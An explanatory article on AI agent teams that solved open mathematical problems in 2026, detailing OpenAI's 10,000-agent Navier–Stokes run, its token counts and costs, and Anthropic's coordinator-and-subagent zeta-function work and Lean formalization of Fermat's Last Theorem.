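# Teams of AI agents that solve open mathematical problems, and what they show about automating research

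## What it means for AI agents to solve an open problem

Between May and December 2026, AI systems from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, solved a series of mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859. In some cases a single AI model produced the argument, in others a mathematician worked with a model, and in one case about 10,000 copies of a model worked simultaneously and exchanged messages. Readers need some vocabulary from both mathematics and AI to judge what these results are worth, as mathematics or as a sign of where AI is going.

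### What counts as a solution

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has published an answer to. Many open problems are conjectures, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines as ideas that mathematicians think are true but have not proved.

A proof settles a conjecture by covering every case. The cycle double cover conjecture, for example, is about graphs, which are networks of dots connected by lines. In the 1970s, several mathematicians guessed that in any graph where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can pick a set of loops that together run along each line exactly twice. Testing a million graphs would not prove this, because the next one might fail. OpenAI's proof of July 2026 covers all such graphs, and Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*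 that eight loops are always enough.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, which move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. He conjectured that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that has the constant determinant but that no other map can undo, as The Next Web explains in *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. An explicit counterexample is also quick to check. Alpöge posted this one on a Sunday, and others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London on Monday, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with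 a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

Sometimes a disproof leaves the underlying question unanswered. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a rescaled square grid, gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The largest possible number of pairs is still unknown, because the best upper limit, which dates from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3). These results left the true exponent somewhere between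 1.014 and 4/3.

Limits like these are bounds, and much of mathematics consists of improving bounds without reaching the answer. This happened with the Riemann hypothesis shortly before its proof. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where the function equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip of width one, and Bernhard Riemann guessed that they all sit on its centre line, at 1/2. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that none of them lies to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing sliver, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. The theorem was a major advance, but the hypothesis stayed open for another six weeks.

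Mathematicians also make progress by proving special cases. Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture of 1991 says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that three mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019 and that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension in October 2026. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Aronszajn and Smith showed in 1954 that the answer is yes for one class of operators, and Per Enflo and Charles Read showed in the 1980s that it is no for some Banach spaces, a broad family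 of spaces. The main remaining case was Hilbert space, the narrower setting that matters most in mathematical physics, and Anthropic published a counterexample there in December 2026.

A few open problems come with a written statement of what counts as a solution. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. One is whether a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can start out smooth and then break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official text has four versions of the problem, and proving any one of them resolves it. Versions A and B would rule out a breakdown, while C and D would establish one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of C and D, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. That still left room for improvement, and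 in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

Headline numbers can include partial solutions. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the problems, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%, and that 78 of the results are counterexamples. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier batch that was also mixed, including several new bounds, the disproof of a conjecture about groups, and the construction of a kind of group that nobody had known to exist.

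### Why mathematicians prize some problems

Erdős posed thousands of questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the one about unit distances was special because it was easy to explain and mathematically deep, and its solution was also influential, since mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems within days.

Other problems matter because many results depend on the answer. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof would turn those conditional results into theorems. Hundreds of computer science papers similarly rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any method must take to solve a basic logic problem, but in October an OpenAI model proved it false.

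Mathematicians also value the new ideas that a solution requires. In an interview that Williams quotes, Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. Thomas Bloom similarly asked whether the unit distance proof had "taught us something new about the problem". He answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such geometric questions than people had suspected.

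A result can be significant without being clearly original or practically useful. Leech and colleagues rate the 7/8 theorem about the zeta function as unprecedented in significance, but they mark its originality as uncertain and its practical use as none.

How long a problem has been open is a weaker guide to its difficulty than it seems. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Howlett that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which keeps it open. He expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A problem that has been open for fifty years may have been worked on the whole time, or it may have been left alone after a few good attempts.

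### Models, agents and teams

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large amount of text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Because a model does much of its reasoning by writing, the number of output tokens is a rough measure of how much work it did. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in producing the Navier–Stokes proof, or roughly a million books of 100,000 words each.

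Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, as distinct from the power used to train it. More test-time compute allows longer reasoning or more attempts. After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI ran its models on the same problem with varying amounts of test-time compute to see how often they succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release needed about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the high-end version of the company's chatbot.

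A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to run code or open a paper, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to write its next step. The software around the model is called the harness, and it supplies the tools, memory, instructions and budget. A multi-agent system is several agents that work on one task and can exchange messages or share results.

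An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, and give it a task. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the full transcript of one subagent, labelled E2. On the evening of 3 August 2026, a Claude model coordinating a larger session briefed E2 to develop an idea about the zeros of the zeta function. No human wrote the brief. E2 worked for about three and a half hours and made 53 tool calls. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a different claim by a route the brief had not suggested.

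Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file matches the problem mathematicians meant.

### The results of 2026

The table gives the main results up to 6 December 2026, by date of announcement.

| Date | Problem | Open for | Developer | What produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | 80 years | OpenAI | One general-purpose model |
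| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture (proved) | About 50 years | OpenAI | A team of up to 64 agents |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture (counterexample) | 87 years | Anthropic | A person with a model |
| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science (full or partial solutions) | Varies | OpenAI | An internal model; number of agents not disclosed |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem (breakdown proved) | About 90 years | OpenAI | A team of about 10,000 agents |
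| 6 October | 372 problems (full or partial solutions) | Varies | OpenAI | Mostly one agent per result |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture (proved) | 35 years | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis (disproved) | Nearly 30 years | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory (existence proved) | 26 years as a Millennium Prize Problem | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
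| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (proved) | 167 years | Anthropic | A person with a model |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem (counterexample) | More than 50 years | Anthropic | An internal model; number of agents not disclosed |

Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus, is older than the table implies. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) dates it to 1954. The Millennium problem has two parts, which are to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The October proof concerns the first part. The starting date of the invariant subspace problem is vague, and "more than 50 years" follows Brownlowe's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (2023).

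The last column relies almost entirely on what the developers chose to disclose. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 7/8 theorem was an exception, and OpenAI has said only that it did not come from the standard procedure. "A person with a model" is even vaguer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes a statement in which Alpöge credits the discovery to himself "working with Claude", which could describe a few prompts or months of close direction.

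For each result in the table, the reader has to judge whether it is right and whether it is new. A computer can confirm that the steps of a proof follow from one another without settling either question. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a review by physicists, found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to establish the claim. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but they also found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. For the invariant subspace problem, a counterexample on a Banach space would only have repeated what Enflo and Read did in the 1980s. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that the Lean statement is about Hilbert space.

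A proof that took 10,000 agents is evidence of different abilities than a proof that took one agent and one prompt, and the two cost very different amounts. What a proof shows about the agents also depends on whether a mathematician steered the work.

Williams offers two readings of the Riemann proof. It may mean that AI is close to the kind of superintelligence that some researchers have warned about for a decade. Or the ability behind it may not reach far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. He thinks nobody yet knows which is right.

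## How 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

A team of about 10,000 agents, the largest in the table above, produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Nearly everything known about how they worked comes from a short post OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 and from what its researchers told reporters the same day. OpenAI was presenting its own unreleased model and chose which details to give.

### What OpenAI proved

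The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The pressure term on the right pushes fluid away from high pressure, and the viscosity term evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring pieces. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid doesn't compress or expand.

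In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have generalized solutions, in which the motion can be rough. The Millennium problem is whether they always have smooth solutions, in which the motion has no jumps or kinks at any scale. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, describes the question as whether physically meaningful solutions always exist.

OpenAI's theorem is that a suitable smooth force can set a fluid at rest moving so that, within a finite time, its speed somewhere grows without limit. Mathematicians call this a singularity. OpenAI describes the motion as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. The total energy stays finite throughout, which is possible because the fast part of the fluid gets so small. As a rough illustration, suppose a spinning region halves in every dimension each time its speed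 doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth while the square of its speed quadruples, so its kinetic energy halves.

Viscosity makes such a collapse hard to achieve. As a rule of thumb, when a swirl halves in width without speeding up, the fluid's tendency to steepen differences in speed doubles, but the smoothing effect of viscosity quadruples. The swirl's speed must therefore at least double each time its width halves, or viscosity smooths it out.

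The outside force makes the problem easier, and without a further condition it would make the problem trivial. Anyone can write down a motion that blows up and then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

Normally this force blows up too, and it is no surprise that an infinite force causes a breakdown. The official problem rules this out by requiring the force to be smooth at all times, including the moment of the breakdown. In OpenAI's proof, terms on the right-hand side become enormous as the vortex collapses, but they cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

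The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, had already come close to this. They built a flow out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, and the combined flow has a singularity. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to one that is not smooth, and according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this is why their results fell short of the Millennium problem. OpenAI's agents overcame this obstacle. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Córdoba says that he and Martínez-Zoroa are "a little bit in shock".

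Of the two statements OpenAI proved, C concerns a fluid that fills infinite space, and D concerns one whose motion repeats in every direction. Their counterparts, A and B, cover only fluids with no outside force. Because C allows such a force, A and C could both be true. OpenAI's theorem resolves the Millennium problem as Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote it for the Clay Institute, but it does not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

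That unforced question matters to mathematicians because they want to know whether the fluid can form a singularity on its own. Some earlier singularities formed in a fluid inside a container, where the boundary might be responsible. Without a boundary, Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A smooth force is still an outside influence, though a much gentler one than a wall or an infinite push.

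Both versions of the question are about equations that ignore the molecules in real fluids, so a singularity marks a place where the equations stop describing the fluid. Surprisingly, viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, does not prevent singularities. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Córdoba said, although many people already expected one in fluids without viscosity.

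### The run, step by step

OpenAI began training the model behind the proof on 28 August. It has described the model only as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its current model at the time. The model was still training when the run started four days later.

On Tuesday 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. (They later realized that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about fluids.) They decided to try the new model on all six open Millennium Prize Problems and a few other important ones. The six included the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

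The agents could run code and look up published mathematics in a stored copy of the internet, without access to the live web. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could exchange messages within their group.

OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. A mathematician who takes on an open problem usually has to guess which way the answer will go, and a wrong guess can waste years. OpenAI had enough agents to pursue both answers at once, so some groups worked on versions that nobody managed to prove.

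OpenAI also gave the agents some problems that it considered easier. One was whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force under the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou of the California Institute of Technology and Guo Luo had found a scenario in which an Euler fluid blows up inside a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler fluid can blow up without an outside force, which surprised the researchers.

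Because of this result, the researchers thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and put the Euler solution in those agents' prompts. The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. The whole search took about 88 hours and the Euler proof took about 50 of them, so this phase lasted at most about 38 hours.

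It is unclear how much the Euler solution helped with the mathematics. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method from Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose version included a force. But he said its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. So the Navier–Stokes proof is probably not just the Euler proof with viscosity added. The Euler solution may have mattered mostly because it led OpenAI to put thousands more agents on the right problem.

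OpenAI encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts to pass them on. The group that found the proof received such guidance. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts: "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents, but people decided when to pool them.

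Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. Within a few days, the team had also grown much larger and received the solution to a related problem and a summary of other groups' ideas. OpenAI reports no group that lacked one of these changes, so its account doesn't show which of them led to the Navier–Stokes solution, or whether a smaller team would have succeeded with the better model from the start.

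The agents reached a proof on Saturday 5 September. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean and verify it, which brought the total to about 105 hours. The formalization therefore did not require the new model, although finding the proof may have required it. OpenAI published the proof and the Lean version on the following Tuesday.

### How much each agent wrote

OpenAI has published totals for the Navier–Stokes work and for the whole effort. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes totals from the overall totals gives the totals for all the other problems, including Euler.

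| | Navier–Stokes | All other problems | Whole effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 170 billion | 300 billion |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens per message | 48,000 | 77,000 | 61,000 |

If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for all 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or roughly a hundred books. That is 41 tokens a second, or a printed page every eight seconds. Each agent would have sent about 270 messages, or three an hour.

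The team grew during the run, so the true rates were probably higher. If the agents had done all the work in the last 38 hours, each would have written 95 tokens a second and sent seven messages an hour. However, the average agent wrote less if the 130 billion tokens include the work of other Navier–Stokes groups, since OpenAI writes that the successful group alone had about 10,000 agents.

The number of tokens per message is more reliable, because it does not depend on how many agents there were or how long they ran. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, or 36,000 words, for every message they sent, which is the length of a short book. They evidently spent most of their effort working alone, on reasoning and code that the others never saw in full.

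The messages may still be important, because a single one with a useful lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one) could redirect hundreds of agents. The average may also hide big differences, for instance if a few agents acted as coordinators and sent most of the messages.

It is also unclear who received the messages. The agents sent 2.7 million over 88 hours, or more than eight a second. If every message had gone to every agent, each would have faced a constant stream of notes while trying to do mathematics. Presumably most messages went to a few agents at a time, or to a shared record that agents consulted when needed.

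Agents working on Navier–Stokes communicated more, relative to how much they wrote, than agents working on the other problems. This may be because larger groups need more coordination or because agents have more to tell one another when a problem is going well, and the totals fit either explanation.

### What the run cost

OpenAI's post doesn't include the cost of solving the problem, but its executives put it in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine a slightly more specific estimate of several million dollars for computing. Brown told Metz that the run was a "very expensive process" and that such costs tend to fall as companies make their systems more efficient.

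A rough calculation from the token counts is consistent with Bubeck's estimate. The software developer Simon Willison calculated on his weblog that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

The fit could be partly luck. Willison points out that outsiders do not know what the internal model costs to run. A more capable model may need more computing power per token, while a public price normally includes some profit. The calculation also leaves out the cost of input tokens, the text that a model reads, and agents that consult papers and one another's messages read a great deal.

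The headline of *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours*, from the AI newsletter Latent Space, gives a much higher cost of more than $40 million alongside the figure of 130 billion tokens. That would be about $300 per million output tokens, six times the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The headline comes with no calculation and is hard to reconcile with what Bubeck said. "Several million dollars" is the better-supported figure because it comes from a named person at OpenAI. Willison's $15 million is instead an estimate of what a customer might have paid for the output on all the problems together, including those the agents failed to solve.

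These figures cover the cost of running the agents, but not the cost of training the model or the salaries of the people who directed the run. Even so, OpenAI spent several times the $1 million prize, which it does not intend to claim.

The Euler result was probably far cheaper. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours, which is 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for a team of 10,000 over 88 hours. If the Euler agents also wrote 41 tokens a second, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost less than $40,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. This is only an estimate, since OpenAI has given no token count for Euler, but it suggests that a university department with access to the model could have afforded one of that week's two main results.

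### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The most important omission from OpenAI's post is the prompts, although OpenAI offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The follow-up prompts matter especially. From OpenAI's description, they could have just listed for each group what the others had found, or they could have directed the agents to pursue one particular idea, which would have been a much larger contribution.

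OpenAI also doesn't say how many groups worked on each version of the problem or how large the unsuccessful ones were. The method looks more dependable if only one group tried to prove C than if dozens of similar groups tried and one succeeded, in which case the proof owed a good deal to the number of attempts. The post also gives no hour for the model upgrade, the pooling of ideas or the arrival of the extra agents, so readers cannot check whether progress sped up after any of them.

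OpenAI describes "a system of coordinating agents" but also doesn't explain how the software harness delivered messages, whether the agents kept a shared record, whether some agents gave orders to others, or what happened when an agent ran out of room for new text. Someone would need these details to repeat the run with a different model.

It also does not list what the agents read. The stored copy of the internet may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and a list of the pages the agents opened would help show how much of the method they took from those papers. What the model learned in training is harder to trace. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but concedes it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

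OpenAI reports almost nothing about the agents' failures. More than half of the output tokens, about 170 billion, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler proof is the only result OpenAI reports from that work. It does not say how many "easier" problems the agents tried and failed to solve, or whether they made any progress on the other five Millennium problems before it reassigned them.

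## How smaller teams divide the work and keep track of it

Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI about how its teams of agents work. It has described two efforts from August 2026, both much smaller than the Navier–Stokes run. In one, a single coordinating agent sent about 60 subagents to look for new results about the Riemann zeta function. In the other, dozens of agents translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. These agents chose most of their tasks themselves from a shared graph of unproved statements.

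The two jobs needed different kinds of organization. Nobody knew what a new theorem about the zeta function would look like, so the first team had to try many unrelated ideas and drop most of them quickly. The Fermat team already had a proof to follow, but its almost 30,000 pieces all had to fit together.

### One coordinator and sixty subagents

The zeta effort began as an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried about 650 ideas in a first session, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, adds that roughly a thousand short-lived agents took part in this session and that it ended with a list of 106 ideas that had survived their own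 tests. The coordinator read the list at the start of a second session and found no partial proof in it. Each idea was a known theorem in other words, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check, or close to a tautology. The coordinator then used the list only to tell subagents what not to repeat.

About 38 hours later the second session had a draft paper that raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line, the centre line of the strip, from 41.6% to 67.2%. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth as many as the Navier–Stokes agents. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November raised the share to 100%, so the run is now most useful as a well-documented example of how a team of agents works.

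The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote each subagent a brief with a target, the mathematical objects to use, the earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of what the subagent would find. According to the first version of the resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line* (Claude, 2026), the main group of research agents also had standing instructions to write out an actual chain of reasoning, name the first step they could not justify, and test their idea on control cases. The control cases are functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that appears to prove the hypothesis for one of them must contain a mistake, and most ideas quickly failed this test.

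Each subagent saw only its brief and the files it had permission to read. It worked alone and sent back a short message at the end. E2, one of two subagents whose transcripts Anthropic published, returned fewer than 2,000 characters after three and a half hours of work. Its notes, scripts and proof stayed on disk, where later subagents could open them. Short reports let one coordinator keep track of sixty lines of work, even though a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. But the coordinator usually judged a result by these summaries and rarely opened the files.

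Afterwards Claude sorted the sixty launches by what they had turned out to be for:

| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Key ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work useful to the paper but not part of the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking and refereeing | 13 |
| Literature review | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

Two of the thirty attempts never ran, because Sumner interrupted the session. Anthropic's announcement describes the six and the seven together as 13 subagents that contributed ideas to the two key subagents. The longer account doesn't support this, since most of the seven worked on separate questions.

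### How the idea emerged

One of the failures led to the theorem. A subagent called R4 had tried to construct an object whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis. It reported that the natural candidate had some negative directions, but the hypothesis required them all to be positive. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas. It then suggested that counting the negative directions might limit the number of zeros off the critical line, and gave the question to E2.

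E2 worked with a matrix, a square table of numbers, that one can calculate from the prime numbers alone but whose structure depends on the zeros. Zeros off the critical line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair can add one negative eigenvalue to the matrix (eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches space in different directions). The coordinator had therefore hoped that a small number of negative eigenvalues would mean few zeros off the line. E2 found no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, but it realized that the matrix could miss zeros off the line, so the count could not show that there were few of them.

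E2 then counted the positive eigenvalues instead. Ignoring some technicalities at the edges, suppose there are N zeros in some range, of which L are on the line. A zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does a whole pair off the line. If P is the number of positive eigenvalues, then

P ≤ L + (N − L)/2, which rearranges to L ≥ 2P − N.

E2 calculated from the primes that P is at least about three quarters of N, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. This already beat the record of 41.6%.

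Sumner next typed "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator found two ways to improve the bound and gave each to a different subagent. One optimized the functions used to build the matrix, which raised the share from 50% to only 50.66%. The other, E2-pairs, replaced one of E2's inequalities with a sharper one and reached two thirds. Combining the two improvements gives 67.2%.

In both cases the coordinator had recommended the wrong method. It asked E2 to count negative eigenvalues. In its brief for E2-pairs, it dismissed the simple inequality (μ − 1)² ≥ 0 as too weak and suggested a different approach, but E2-pairs built its proof on a new way of using that inequality. The briefs were still valuable because they supplied the right objects and goals, but subagents that followed them strictly would probably have found neither result.

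### Checking by other agents

The coordinator's first response to E2's claim was "my prior is that it's wrong". According to Anthropic's transcripts, it sent the claim to three referees, each of which had to attack a different part of the argument without seeing the others' reports:

- Referee A looked for zeros outside the chosen range that might inflate the count of positive eigenvalues. It crowded the edges of the range with hundreds of artificial zeros, none of them on the line, in an attempt to produce a false result.
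- Referee B checked whether the calculation with primes secretly assumed the Riemann hypothesis.
- Referee C checked the linear algebra and ran the whole argument on the control functions, to see whether it would claim too many zeros on the line for them.

None of the three referees refuted the argument, but A found a gap in it. E2 had made a false assumption about a second matrix used along the way, and A suggested doing without that matrix. B found the same gap independently. A fourth referee turned A's suggestion into a rigorous repair.

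Another subagent received only the statement of the prime calculation, proved it again from scratch, and also found that the assumption was false. A literature agent looked for earlier versions of the theorem and asked why specialists with the same ingredients had not drawn the same conclusion. It found part of E2's first result in a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, but not the main claim. The search did not settle who deserved credit. Anthropic revised the announcement three days later to credit Aryan, whose work predated some of the papers originally named.

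The E2-pairs inequality went through a similar process. One referee had to prove it without seeing the existing proof, and did so in under two minutes. The referee then tested the inequality on about 100,000 random cases and several hundred designed to break it, and found no counterexample.

Three subagents independently found the same false assumption, so blind referees with narrow tasks can evidently catch technical mistakes. Agreement among the referees is weaker evidence that the whole theorem was right, because they were copies of one model and could share blind spots. One of the last referees was at least 99% confident in the new inequality but only about 40% confident in the full theorem, because it depended heavily on the calculation with primes.

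After ten rounds of checks, the coordinator concluded that more rounds would add little and that a human number theorist should read the paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, then examined the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to formalize it in Lean.

Further referees, all instances of the same model, read the circulated draft and found that it had proved a stronger theorem than it stated. The draft showed that half of the zeros are both on the line and simple (not repeated). The revised paper, Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, proves this for two thirds of them.

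### A shared graph for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents formalized a later exposition of his argument, meaning they rewrote known mathematics so a computer could check it. Before this, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, put the odds that Wiles was right at 99.9%. He wrote that the new version "adds nothing" to the mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but he was impressed by how much the agents had formalized and how fast.

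The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The agents wrote about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. On average they finished almost two theorems a minute, far too many for one coordinator to assign and read.

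Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab had built with collaborators. One of them, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project.

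Prove2Me organizes a project as a graph of cards, each containing one theorem statement. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the system with a theorem about cubes in any number of dimensions, known as the sensitivity conjecture. It says that if you pick more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them must be joined by edges to √n or more of the others you picked. Hao Huang proved it in 2019. Formalizing his proof on the platform goes as follows:

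1. An agent posts the theorem as a card. The card holds the statement in Lean, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. The agent is supposed to search existing cards first. Prove2Me accepts the card if the Lean code compiles, and after that nobody can edit the statement.
2. Any agent may work on any open card, and a card can have several proofs. An agent can submit a full proof, or it can submit a proof-sketch, which relies on other cards that may still be unproved. Huang's theorem follows from three main lemmas and a small helper, so one agent can write the deduction and leave those for others.
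3. The platform compiles each submission. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the statement on the card, with no gaps and no added assumptions except the cards it imports. An agent can also disprove a card by proving its negation.
4. When every card that a proof-sketch relies on has a proof, the platform marks the original theorem as proved. This can set off a chain of further theorems that were waiting for it.

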